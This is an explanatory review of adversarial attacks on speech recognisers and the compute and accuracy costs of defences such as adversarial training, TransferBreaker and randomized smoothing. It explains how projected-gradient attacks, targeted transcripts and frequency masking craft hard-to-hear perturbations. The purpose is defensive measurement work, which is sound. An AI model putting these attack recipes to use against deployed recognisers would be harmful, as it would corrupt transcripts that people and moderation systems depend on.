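# The cost of making speech recognition robust to adversarial attack

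## Attacks on speech recognition and how robustness is measured

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns speech into text. Captions, call-centre records and voice assistants depend on it. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the audio, computed to make the software err. A person can still understand the altered recording, but the software may transcribe it as nonsense or as a sentence the speaker never said. Researchers demonstrated the first such attacks on neural recognisers around 2017, and Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, then made a recogniser output whole sentences of their choosing.

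Defending a speech recogniser against these attacks can reduce its errors on attacked recordings, but it can also increase errors on ordinary recordings and lengthen training. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) measured these effects by adapting four public models to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic and then attacking them. Without a defence, the models made 16.4 errors per hundred spoken words on ordinary recordings and 92.6 on attacked ones. With the defence, the attacked figure fell to 27.8 and the ordinary figure rose to 18.9. Training also took longer. For one of the models, each pass through about 30 hours of Polish speech took 5.20 hours on a single graphics card instead of 0.42. Whether the defence is worthwhile depends partly on how much the attacker knows, since a better-informed attacker pushed the error rate of the defended Polish and Portuguese models back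 up to about 43.

### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers. LibriSpeech, the collection of audiobook recordings used in many of the experiments, has 16,000 numbers for each second of speech. Some recognisers use these numbers directly. Others first compute a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A neural network called the encoder converts either input into a sequence of vectors, each covering a short slice of audio called a frame, and a decoder converts the vectors into text.

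Differences between decoders matter under attack. A model built on connectionist temporal classification (CTC) outputs either a letter or a "blank", meaning no new letter, for each frame. The software then merges repeats and drops the blanks. No output feeds back into a later one. Meta's wav2vec 2.0 and MMS models work like this. An encoder-decoder model such as OpenAI's Whisper instead generates one word piece at a time from a vocabulary of more than 50,000, and each piece depends on the audio and the pieces before it.

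Both designs are in wide use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists 78 decoders among open models as of March 2026, counting hybrids twice. Of these, 44 write piece by piece, 26 use CTC, and eight are transducers, a related design that advances through the audio while taking account of the text so far. On the English tests, Whisper Large v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC 1.1B have almost the same error rate, 7.44% and 7.40%, but on the same hardware Whisper transcribes 146 seconds of audio per second of computing and Parakeet transcribes 2,730.

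When a perturbation corrupts the encoder's vectors, Whisper's decoder may repeat itself in a loop or produce fluent text unrelated to the audio. In one example from Nafez and colleagues, a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late was transcribed as a subtitling credit and a thank-you for watching. Someone reading only that transcript would see no sign of an error. CTC models mostly swap, drop or break up words near the corrupted frames, so their errors are visible in the transcript.

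### Counting the errors

Word error rate (WER) is the standard measure of a transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N × 100%

Here S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number spoken. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the speaker says "This is the human ASR output" and the transcript reads "Thus is the real ASR output". That is two substitutions in six words, or a WER of 33%. WER can exceed 100% because added words count as errors and nothing limits their number. Attacks raised the unadapted MMS model's WER on Portuguese to 171%, largely because the model split single words into several malformed pieces.

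Evaluators usually standardise the reference and system transcripts before counting errors. Srivastav and colleagues remove punctuation and fillers such as "um", convert text to lower case, and standardise spellings and numerals. Skipping this step generally raises the WER for the same transcripts, so error rates from different papers are directly comparable only if the recordings and text rules match.

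Measuring robustness requires at least two word error rates (WER). Clean WER is the rate on unaltered audio, and adversarial WER is the rate on attacked audio, measured against what the speaker really said. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular transcript, so WER can also be measured against that text; an untargeted attack only aims to spoil the correct transcript. Suppose the attacker in the example above wants "Transfer $1000 from my account" and the system outputs "Transfer a sand from my account". Every word differs from what the speaker said, so the adversarial WER is 100%. Compared with the attacker's five-word text, the output has two errors, a WER of 40%. A defender wants a low WER against the speaker's words and a high WER against the attacker's text, and either can change without the other.

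Researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks deserve more attention. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets untargeted attacks aside because they often produced only spelling errors. Nafez and colleagues reply that an attacker only needs to ruin the transcript to get past content moderation, keyword search or compliance monitoring. The newer results support them, at least on severity, since an adversarial WER above 90% is well beyond misspelling. In principle, a recogniser that always kept the right transcript would also defeat targeted attacks, but Nafez and colleagues neither prove such a guarantee nor test targeted attacks.

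### How an attack finds its perturbation

Most of the measurements use projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative method that searches for a harmful perturbation within a fixed size limit. Write x for the recording, δ for the perturbation, y for the true transcript, f for the recogniser and L for its loss, a number that grows as the output departs from y. One step of an untargeted attack is:

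δ ← clip_ε [ δ + α · sign( ∇_δ L( f(x + δ), y ) ) ]

The gradient, ∇_δ L, gives the direction in which to change each number in the recording to increase the loss. The step moves every number by a fixed amount α in that direction. The clip operation then keeps the perturbation of each number within the limit ε, and the procedure repeats. A targeted attack replaces y with the attacker's text and subtracts the step to reduce the loss.

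The number of attack steps has a large effect on the measured WER. Joshi and colleagues attacked an undefended recogniser at one fixed size limit and measured an adversarial WER of 63.6% after 7 steps and 97.8% after 500. A defence tested only against a short attack may therefore look more robust than it is. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so long attacks take a lot of compute, which keeps test sets small. Joshi and colleagues used 100 utterances. Nafez and colleagues used about four hours of speech per language and gave no error bars, citing the resources needed to repeat the runs. Differences of a percentage point or less between two defences mean little on samples of this size.

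### How faint the perturbation is

Studies state the size limit as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the strength of the speech relative to the perturbation. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, define it in decibels as:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀( ‖x‖ / ‖δ‖ )

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in the signal, which measures its overall amplitude. A higher SNR means a fainter perturbation. At 30 dB, the perturbation has about 3.2% of the speech's amplitude (10^(−30/20)) and, because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, one thousandth of its power. At 27 dB, the limit in the *TransferBreaker* tests, it has about 4.5% of the amplitude and 1/500 of the power. At 20 dB, it has a tenth of the amplitude. Olivier and Raj cite 30 to 40 dB for Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks on DeepSpeech2,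 an older CTC model with no defence.

At 27 dB, according to Nafez and colleagues, a listener hears a faint, steady hiss in the pauses between words. Their evidence comes from automatic scores rather than human listeners. The speech scored 0.97 out of 1 for intelligibility and 3.0 for sound quality, on a scale with a maximum of 4.5.

SNR alone does not determine whether a perturbation is audible, because a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called frequency masking. Qin and colleagues used this effect to hide perturbations under the speech, and recruited 80 people online to listen. When they heard one clip at a time, listeners reported noise in 19% of clean clips, 23% of clips with masked perturbations and 66% of clips made with the earlier Carlini and Wagner method. The difference between the clean and masked clips was not statistically significant. When listeners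 compared those two versions side by side, they picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Masking did less well in a later study, *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), where 25 mostly young listeners rated 82% of the originals as clean but only 36% of the masked examples. The attacks and listeners differed between the studies, and the context may have too. People judge a clip partly by the other clips they hear. Qin and colleagues saw reports of noise on clean clips fall from 19% to 6% when the same experiment included obviously noisy ones. Masking seems to make a perturbation hard to notice in passing, but not inaudible. The 2023 listeners could still transcribe the speech correctly, and in the vast majority of cases they heard none of the attacker's words.

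### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the target model's parameters and gradients and can run projected gradient descent (PGD) on it directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another that they cannot inspect. This often works when the hidden model is derived from a public one, as many commercial recognisers may be. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and designs the attack around it, with or without access to the model.

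Attackers also differ in how much of the speech they have. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) distinguish attackers who have the whole recording, those who must act while the speaker is still talking, and those who prepare one perturbation to use on all utterances. An attacker who has only the start of an utterance is at a disadvantage, but they show that the attacker can partly overcome this by predicting the words to come.

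Nafez and colleagues measured how the WER of their defended Polish models changes as the attacker learns more about the models. The table gives the results in per cent.

| What the attacker has | Whisper-Medium | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean WER) | 12.0 | 16.8 |
| The public base model | 24.2 | 24.8 |
| Also the defence procedure, applied to other public speech | 44.1 | 40.7 |
| Also the defender's own training data | 48.6 | 45.2 |
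| The defended model itself (white-box) | 57.5 | 54.5 |

The score rises most when the attacker learns the defence procedure, which is often published. This is the main reason a defence must be tested against an adaptive attack before anyone relies on its score. A simpler version of the same defence, which trains only on perturbations computed for the public base model, scored 22.4% against the basic transfer attack on Polish Whisper-Medium, slightly better than the full version's 24.2%. Against the adaptive attacker, the simpler version's score rose to 57.6% and the full version's to 44.1%, so a team that tested only the transfer attack would have chosen the weaker defence.

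Some defences fail an adaptive test more completely. Joshi and colleagues placed a denoiser, a network trained to remove adversarial noise, in front of their recogniser and added a little random noise. When the attacker could also compute gradients through the denoiser, 500 steps of PGD still brought the adversarial WER to 94.1%, against 97.8% with no defence. Olivier and Raj, drawing on earlier work on images, raise the related problem that randomness and operations that block gradients can make PGD fail because it lacks a usable gradient, even though the model is just as vulnerable. A fair test therefore has to average out the randomness and work around the blocked gradients.

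White-box adaptive testing is deliberately pessimistic, because few real attackers have a private model's parameters. In the experiments above, even attacks built on a copy trained on the defender's own data fell about 8 to 9 points short of attacks with full access. The white-box figure is better read as the worst case for that kind of attack than as a forecast. It does not cover other kinds of attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports one that keeps error rates high on models whose defences hold against conventional perturbations.

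### Three costs

Defences charge for robustness in computing at training time, in computing at every transcription, and in extra errors on clean speech.

Adversarial training requires the most extra compute during training, because it trains the model on perturbed examples and generates new ones throughout. Nafez and colleagues ran ten PGD steps for each example. Over four passes through the data, ordinary training of Whisper-Medium took about 1.7 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), standard adversarial training took 11.6, and their own method took 20.8. A team does this training once for each version of a model, however much audio the model later transcribes.

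Randomized smoothing adds computation for every recording because it transcribes several copies of the input, each with different random noise, and combines the results. Using sixteen copies takes roughly sixteen times the computing, which would slow Whisper Large v3 from transcribing 146 seconds of audio per second to about nine. Adversarial training adds no computation during transcription because the finished model is the same size as before.

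Either method can cause extra errors on clean speech, which affect users rather than the computing budget. In the *TransferBreaker* experiments, the word error rate on clean speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%, or 25 more errors per thousand words, an increase of about 15%.

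## Adversarial training and its computing cost

Every step of adversarial training includes an attack on the model being trained. The method comes from image classification. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, write its aim as a min-max problem:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and E for the average over the training recordings. The other symbols mean the same as in the attack formula. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most harmful perturbation, and the outer minimum is the trainer's search for weights that keep the loss low despite that perturbation.

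Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates the solution with a few steps of PGD. The weights change after every training step, so a perturbation computed for the old weights may no longer be the most harmful one. Training therefore repeats the search for every batch, which accounts for most of the extra computation.

### Counting the work in one step

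With K steps of PGD, one training step runs as follows:

1. Take a small batch of recordings and their transcripts. Nafez and colleagues used four recordings at a time for Whisper-Medium and eight for wav2vec 2.0.
2. Start from a perturbation of zero and run K steps of PGD against the model with its current weights. The forward pass of each step computes the loss, and the backward pass computes the gradient with respect to the audio.
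3. Run both the clean and the perturbed recordings through the model, and compute the loss of each against the true transcript.
4. Update the weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses. Nafez and colleagues gave the loss on perturbed audio four times the weight of the loss on clean audio.

Counting the forward and backward passes gives a rough estimate of the computation required, not a measurement. Suppose a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation and a backward pass takes 2, as *RanAT4BIE* (2025), a study of adversarial training for biomedical text, also assumes. About half of the backward pass computes gradients for the inputs, and the other half computes gradients for the weights.

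An ordinary training step then costs 3 units. A PGD step does not touch the weights, so it needs only the input half of the backward pass and costs 2 units. Ten PGD steps cost 20, and the update on clean and perturbed audio costs another 6. The total is 26 units, or 8.7 times an ordinary step. For any number of attack steps, the ratio is:

cost relative to ordinary training = (2K + 6) / 3

With one attack step the ratio is 2.7, and with 50 it is 35. This is why training attacks usually have far fewer steps than the attacks researchers use for testing. Nafez and colleagues tested with 50 steps but trained with ten. To compensate, they allowed louder perturbations in training, at 22 dB instead of 27, which is about 1.8 times the amplitude. A louder perturbation takes no more computing than a faint one, and its audibility doesn't matter in training.

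### Measured times and memory

Nafez and colleagues timed three kinds of training on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, using about 30 hours of Polish speech. Their TransferBreaker method adds several components to standard adversarial training. The ratios in brackets are relative to the time for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model.

| Training method | Whisper-Medium: hours per pass | Whisper-Medium: peak memory | wav2vec 2.0: hours per pass | wav2vec 2.0: peak memory |
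|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.42 | 17.2 GB | 0.14 | 18.1 GB |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 2.91 (6.9×) | 18.9 GB | 1.00 (7.1×) | 18.4 GB |
| TransferBreaker | 5.20 (12.4×) | 21.7 GB | 1.80 (12.9×) | 19.3 GB |

The standard method took about seven times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, somewhat less than the estimate of 8.7. The estimate leaves out work done once per training step with or without an attack, such as loading the audio and updating the weights. A little under one unit of this work per step would explain the difference for both models. The two models differ in size and design, but their ratios are nearly the same, as expected if the number of passes determines the training time.

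Adversarial training increases memory use much less than training time. The PGD steps run one after another and can reuse the same memory, so ten steps need little more memory than one. Standard adversarial training added 1.7 GB for Whisper-Medium and 0.3 GB for wav2vec 2.0. A team that can fine-tune one of these models can therefore probably train it adversarially on the same GPU, though training will take longer.

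At least for the basic transfer attack, the choice of perturbations mattered far more than the number of training passes. Nafez and colleagues found that doubling standard adversarial training of the Polish Whisper-Medium model from four passes to eight lowered the adversarial WER under that attack from 44.0% to 41.5%. Eight passes take about 23 hours at the measured speed. Four passes of TransferBreaker took slightly less time and lowered the WER to 24.2%.

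### What TransferBreaker adds to the bill

TransferBreaker is meant for private models fine-tuned from public ones, where an outside attacker has only the public model. Nafez and colleagues argue that standard adversarial training covers too much for this situation, and they support the argument with an approximation for small perturbations:

max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L( f(x + δ), y ) ≈ L( f(x), y ) + ε · ‖∇_x L( f(x), y )‖

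The last term is the size of the gradient, which standard training can keep small only by making the model less sensitive in every direction at once. Perturbations computed on the public model point only in directions where that model is weak, so training the private model on them reduces its sensitivity only in those directions. This is a smaller task, but it leaves the private model more exposed to an attacker who can find other directions.

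The simplest component of TransferBreaker uses these perturbations. It keeps a frozen copy of the public model in memory beside the model in training and runs PGD on the frozen copy. The search takes 20 units, the same as in standard adversarial training. The frozen copy takes up less memory than a second model in training would, because the optimiser stores nothing for weights that never change. TransferBreaker as a whole needed 2.8 GB more memory than the standard method for Whisper-Medium and 0.9 GB more for wav2vec 2.0.

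To resist attackers who know the defence, Nafez and colleagues added perturbations computed from mixed gradients. At each PGD step, the software computes one gradient on the public model and another on the model being trained, scales them to the same size and combines them. The model being trained contributes 5% of the mix at the first step and 50% at the tenth. Each perturbation should then work against both models, as an attack must in order to transfer. Computing two gradients per step doubles the computation for the search to 40 units.

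TransferBreaker limits this computation by choosing one of two kinds of perturbation at random, with equal odds, at each training step. Nafez and colleagues also tried using both at every step. Training Whisper-Medium then took 40.5 hours instead of 20.8, and the adversarial WER under the basic transfer attack improved by only 0.4 points.

The remaining component is a penalty on the model's internal representations. Write h_t(x + δ) for the encoder output of the model in training on perturbed audio, h_b(x) for the frozen model's encoder output on the clean recording, and d for the number of values compared. The penalty is:

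(1/d) · ‖ h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x) ‖²

The penalty is large when the perturbation has pushed the encoder's output far from what the public model produces for clean speech. Nafez and colleagues had noticed that recordings with the most transcription errors under attack also tended to show the largest shifts. The penalty reuses the pass over perturbed audio that training already needs, so it adds only a forward pass through the frozen encoder, or at most 1 unit.

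The average training step thus takes about 30 units for the search, 6 for the update and 1 for the penalty. The total of 37 units is 12.3 times that of an ordinary step, close to the measured 12.4 and 12.9, though part of this agreement is luck. By the same count, TransferBreaker should take 1.4 times as long as standard adversarial training, but the measured ratio is 1.8. Nafez and colleagues do not break the time down by component, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Running two models on one card may slow both.

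Storing the public-model perturbations might reduce the computing required. The frozen model never changes and the search always starts from zero, so a given recording should receive the same perturbation on every pass through the data, and a team could compute it once. If the team trained only on these perturbations for four passes, the count would fall from 8.7 times ordinary training to about 3.7. Nafez and colleagues do not report trying this. Stored perturbations would not work with audio that changes from pass to pass, as in many data augmentation schemes. Training only on them would also give up the mixed gradients, which provide most of the protection against an attacker who knows the defence.

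### From 30 hours of audio to a pretraining corpus

Thirty hours is a small training set. The next table scales the Whisper-Medium times to larger training sets, assuming that computing time grows in proportion to the hours of audio. The largest set is 680,000 hours, the amount OpenAI used to train the original Whisper models in 2022.

| Training audio | Ordinary | Standard adversarial | TransferBreaker |
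|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours, four passes | 1.7 GPU-hours | 11.6 GPU-hours | 20.8 GPU-hours |
| 10,000 hours, four passes | 560 GPU-hours | 3,880 GPU-hours | 6,930 GPU-hours |
| 680,000 hours, one pass | 9,500 GPU-hours | 66,000 GPU-hours | does not apply |

With 30 hours of audio, the extra computation hardly matters, because even the slowest method finishes in less than a day on one consumer graphics card. Languages with little recorded speech require even less computation. Nafez and colleagues applied TransferBreaker to Finnish and Vietnamese with about 2.5 hours of original training speech each, which they expanded fourfold by augmentation.

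On 10,000 hours of transcribed speech, TransferBreaker would take one GPU about nine and a half months, or eight GPUs five weeks if the work divided evenly. At an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour, it would cost about $6,900, compared with $560 for ordinary fine-tuning. A company with that much transcribed speech has probably spent far more on collecting it, so the delay may be a bigger obstacle than the money.

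To pretrain a robust model from the start, one pass of standard adversarial training over the Whisper corpus would take 66,000 GPU-hours, or seven and a half years on a single GPU, and pretraining usually needs more than one pass. TransferBreaker does not apply, because it needs an earlier public model to attack. At a dollar per GPU-hour, the pass would cost $66,000, which is more than many university groups can afford. A large AI company could afford it, but would have to weigh it against using the same computing to run almost seven ordinary passes or train a larger model, either of which might improve transcription for every user.

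The assumption of linear scaling is weakest at this end of the table. Whisper's standard preprocessing pads every recording to 30 seconds. The 30 hours of Polish speech came from Common Voice, where volunteers read short prompts aloud, so much of the computing was probably used to process padding. A corpus cut into full 30-second segments would need fewer passes for the same amount of speech, so the pretraining figures could be several times too high. Padding should affect ordinary and adversarial training alike, so the ratio of about seven is more reliable than the totals.

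Ordinary fine-tuning did little to make a model robust when Nafez and colleagues tested it with up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. Between 30 and 1,000 hours of training, the error rate on clean speech kept falling, but the error rate under attacks computed on the public model dropped by only four or five points and remained near 82%.

### Cheaper attacks during training

Most of the cost comes from the ten PGD steps, so taking fewer would reduce it. Early work on speech used a single step. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018), Sun, Yeh and colleagues trained an acoustic model, the part of an older recogniser that maps sound to units of speech. For each batch, they updated the model on the original data, moved every input value by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the loss, and updated the model again on the result.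 By the count above, this takes 2 to 2.7 times as much computation as ordinary training, depending on whether the attack reuses a gradient from the first update.

Sun and colleagues used adversarial training to help a model cope with background noise and poor microphones. On Aurora-4, a benchmark of read speech with added noise and microphone distortion, the average WER fell from 11.05% to 9.49%, though it rose slightly on the clean subset, from 3.21% to 3.51%. In a further experiment that also used a teacher model trained on clean speech, random changes gave a WER of 9.48% and adversarial changes of the same size gave 8.50%, so the direction of the perturbation mattered as well as its size. Sun and colleagues did not test the model against attacks, and these results do not show that it would withstand a longer attack.

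Research on images gives reason to doubt it. Teymourian and colleagues describe two well-known shortcuts. "Free" adversarial training, from 2019, uses one backward pass both to update the weights and to compute the next perturbation, so the attack adds almost no work. The perturbation is slightly out of date by the time the model trains on it, but the weights change little between updates. "Fast" adversarial training, from 2020, takes a single attack step from a random starting point. By the count above, taking one attack step instead of ten would reduce the work by about 70%, which would cut each pass for Whisper-Medium from 2.91 hours to roughly one.

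Single-step training can fail suddenly, a failure researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Within a few passes through the data, accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to nearly zero, while accuracy against the single-step attack used in training rises and can exceed accuracy on clean images. Teymourian and colleagues attribute this to training with perturbations of a fixed size. The model learns to resist perturbations of that size but becomes vulnerable to smaller ones. In one example, a model trained at a perturbation size of 8 (on the 0–255 scale of pixel brightness) resisted single-step attacks of size 6 but was much weaker against those of size 2.

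The remedy, SORA, keeps the single step but varies its size. It uses the gradient from the previous batch to estimate how sharply the loss surface curves, sets the maximum step accordingly, and draws a random size below that maximum for each pixel value. The paper also identifies an early warning of collapse that takes almost no computation. The warning is a drop in agreement between the gradient used for the attack and the gradient from the weight update that follows. In one run this agreement began to fall about 50 batches before the single-step and multi-step accuracies visibly separated.

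SORA's gain over two earlier single-step methods was much larger on a set of medical images than on a set of everyday photographs. Under a strong collection of attacks, the earlier methods kept only about 1.9% accuracy on the medical images, while SORA kept 35.5%. On the photographs, SORA kept 18.6% and the earlier methods kept 15.5% and 17.2%. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the earlier methods, but found none that worked on the medical images without a significant loss elsewhere. Repeating such a search for every dataset can use up the computing that a single-step method is meant to save.

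SORA has only been tested on image classifiers, which choose one label per image. A speech recogniser's loss depends on a whole sequence of words, and SORA's curvature estimate may be less reliable for that kind of loss. A speech team that tried single-step training would need to run a multi-step attack on held-out recordings regularly during training. Running it on a few hundred recordings after each pass would take little computation compared with the amount that single-step training saves.

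Attacking only some of the batches also reduces computation. *RanAT4BIE* estimates that this method, random adversarial training, can cut computation by up to 50%, a theoretical limit for a very large number of attack steps. With ten steps, perturbing a random half of the batches would lower the average from 26 units to 14.5, a reduction of 44%. The estimate does not cover how much robustness a recogniser would lose.

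### Making a shared model robust once

Organisations often build several products on one speech model, and adversarially training each one repeats much of the same work. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) instead made the shared model robust once, before choosing the tasks. They then froze it and trained only a small classifier for each task.

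A classifier divides the space of internal representations into regions, one for each answer. Perturbing a recording moves its representation within this space. If it moves less than the margin, which is its original distance from the nearest boundary, the answer cannot change. The classifier can therefore be made more robust by reducing this movement or widening the margin.

In the computationally intensive stage, Mousavi and colleagues trained the model to shift less under attack, making three passes through 100 hours of speech without transcripts. For each recording, ten PGD steps searched for the perturbation that shifted the model's layers most, giving more weight to the layers that moved furthest. The update then reduced that shift while keeping the representation of clean speech close to the original. Covering all the layers was important because each later task uses its own mixture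 of them. On wav2vec 2.0, robust accuracy, the share of recordings classified correctly under all four attacks in the test at 30 dB, rose by 43.8 points with this method and by 22.6 points when training protected only the final layer.

The stage that needs less computing widens the margin by adjusting only the task's classifier, using clean recordings and no attacks. Because the shared model is frozen, the software can compute the representations once and store them, so even 50 passes take little time.

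On an RTX 4090, the shared stage took 18.9 GPU-hours and the margin stage took 0.37 GPU-hours per task. Full adversarial training took 10.7 GPU-hours per task. The shared approach therefore uses more GPU time for one task (19.3 GPU-hours against 10.7), slightly less for two (19.6 against 21.4), and less than half as much for the four tasks in the study (20.4 against 42.8).

The shared approach uses less computing but gives weaker protection. Averaged over the four tasks on wav2vec 2.0, robust accuracy was 50.4% with the shared approach, 63.0% with full adversarial training and about 2% with no defence. On clean recordings, the shared approach was slightly more accurate than full adversarial training, at 82.9% against 81.6%. It may suit a team with many tasks and limited computing power, but a team that expects determined attackers would probably choose full adversarial training.

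All four tasks were classification: spotting keywords, identifying the speaker's intent, recognising the speaker and recognising emotion. Transcription is harder to protect in this way. The classifiers average over the whole recording, which can partly hide a large shift in a few frames, but a transcription model has to get the words in those frames right too. Developers also usually retrain much or all of the network for a new language, as Nafez and colleagues did, and this could undo some of the robustness in the shared model. If the robustness survived, a company adapting one model to ten languages would do most of the computing for adversarial training once instead of ten times.

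## What adversarial training does to error rates

Adversarial training happens once, but the change in error rates affects every transcript the model later produces. Nafez and colleagues measured that change in four public models, each fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, making twelve combinations of model and language. They trained each combination in three ways, then tested it on clean recordings and under the basic transfer attack, in which the attacker has only the public model. They report word error rate (WER) and character error rate (CER), which counts replaced, missing and added characters instead of words. The table gives the averages in per cent.

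| Training method | Clean WER | Clean CER | WER under attack | CER under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4 | 4.3 | 92.6 | 48.3 |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3 | 5.7 | 42.8 | 16.4 |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9 | 5.2 | 27.8 | 9.0 |

Under attack, the TransferBreaker models still got more than one word in four wrong, but only about one character in eleven. Many of the wrong words were therefore probably close to the right ones, so a reader could often guess the intended word, but a keyword search would miss it. The attacked models were not much worse than the public models before any fine-tuning, which averaged 24.5% WER on clean speech.

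Ordinary fine-tuning lowered clean WER by 8.1 points, from 24.5% to 16.4%. Standard adversarial fine-tuning lost 3.9 points of that improvement, nearly half, and TransferBreaker lost 2.5, a little under a third.

### The clean penalty by model and language

The differences vary widely around the 2.5-point average. Each cell below shows clean WER after ordinary fine-tuning, clean WER with TransferBreaker, and the difference in brackets.

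| Model | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 12.2 → 16.8 (+4.6) | 19.8 → 23.9 (+4.1) | 22.9 → 26.4 (+3.5) |
| MMS | 8.9 → 10.7 (+1.8) | 14.2 → 16.4 (+2.2) | 24.7 → 28.5 (+3.8) |
| Whisper-Medium | 9.6 → 12.0 (+2.4) | 12.5 → 15.1 (+2.6) | 24.7 → 26.2 (+1.5) |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 9.6 → 11.8 (+2.2) | 12.6 → 12.7 (+0.1) | 24.9 → 26.3 (+1.4) |

The penalty depended more on the model than on the language. Averaged over languages, it ranged from 1.2 points for Whisper Large v3 Turbo to 4.1 for wav2vec 2.0. Averaged over models, it stayed between 2.3 and 2.8 points for every language. Users would notice it more in Polish, where errors rose by about 27%, than in Arabic, where the models already made many errors and the increase was about 10%.

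At the low end, a difference of 0.1 points is too small to distinguish from zero. If people speak about 100 words a minute, the four hours of test speech contain about 24,000 words, so 0.1 points is about 24 words. At the high end, the Polish wav2vec 2.0 model lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Its clean WER was 18.8% before fine-tuning, 12.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 16.8% with TransferBreaker.

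TransferBreaker did better than standard adversarial fine-tuning under the transfer attack in all twelve combinations, and on clean speech in eleven. The exception was Whisper Large v3 Turbo on Polish, where clean WER was 10.8% with the standard method and 11.8% with TransferBreaker.

The increase in clean WER was no larger in two languages with very little training speech. With about 2.5 hours of Finnish, Whisper-Medium's clean WER rose from 15.8% to 17.6%, while its WER under attack fell from 96.3% to 26.0%. With about 2.3 hours of Vietnamese, clean WER rose from 20.7% to 22.1% and WER under attack fell from 94.3% to 34.6%.

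Error rates under attack depend on which attack is used. Nafez and colleagues also tried seven other attacks, all with the same limit on the perturbation's size, on three of the models in Polish and Portuguese. In each case, the strongest attack raised TransferBreaker's WER 1.4 to 3.6 points above the result from their usual attack. The average of 27.8% is therefore slightly too low, but the difference is small compared with the drop from 92.6%.

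### Better-informed attackers

Much of this protection depends on the attacker knowing little about the defended model. On Polish Whisper-Medium, an attacker with only the public model raised TransferBreaker's WER about 12 points above its clean level. An attacker who trained a copy with the same defence raised it about 32 points, and a white-box attacker about 46.

The next table compares the training methods at the two extremes. The figures are averages over Whisper-Medium and wav2vec 2.0 in Polish and Portuguese. "Public-model perturbations only" is the simpler version of TransferBreaker that never attacks the model being trained.

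| Training method | Clean WER | Attack using the public model | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.5 | 91.6 | not reported |
| Public-model perturbations only | 16.1 | 24.7 | 65.6 |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 18.2 | 40.6 | 57.6 |
| TransferBreaker | 17.0 | 25.9 | 57.8 |

TransferBreaker leads the standard method by about 15 points against an attacker with only the public model, but has no lead in the white-box test. Its lead is small against an attacker who trains a copy with the same defence. Over the six combinations that Nafez and colleagues tested this way, TransferBreaker averaged 43.1%, the standard method 45.0% and the simpler version 56.7%. A team that expects attackers to copy its defence would gain little protection from TransferBreaker's longer training, but would still get a lower clean WER than with the standard method.

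This kind of attacker gained little from extra effort. When Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations on six saved versions of the attacker's copy at once, which took about twelve times the computation, WER on the Polish models rose by only about two points. The transcripts were already poor under the simpler attack on a single copy, which corrupted about one character in five for Polish Whisper-Medium.

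### Why clean accuracy falls

Nafez and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy a well-known trade-off and cite three machine-learning papers from outside speech research. The papers differ on whether the loss is unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argue that accurate and robust classifiers sometimes have to rely on different features of the input. They use a small artificial problem, described below with illustrative numbers.

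A classifier must predict a label that is either +1 or −1. Its inputs are one strong cue and 100 weak cues. The strong cue equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. Each weak cue equals 0.3 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it has the right sign only about 62% of the time. Averaging all 100 weak cues reduces the noise to 0.1, and the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. On clean inputs, the classifier therefore does best by relying on the weak cues.

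Suppose an attacker can shift every number by up to 0.6. The attacker can move the average of the weak cues from +0.3 to −0.3, and a classifier that relies on them will be wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift cannot reverse the sign of the strong cue. To withstand the attack, the classifier has to rely on the strong cue and accept a clean error rate of 5%. More data or a larger network would not help, because the attacker could still reverse the weak cues. Speech may contain similar weak cues. The faint hiss of an "f" or a "th", for example, could be little louder than the perturbations used in training.

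Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the error rate under attack into two parts:

error under attack = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that a permitted perturbation could make it get wrong. The TRADES training method lets a team adjust the weight of boundary error relative to error on clean inputs, and so choose how much clean accuracy to give up.

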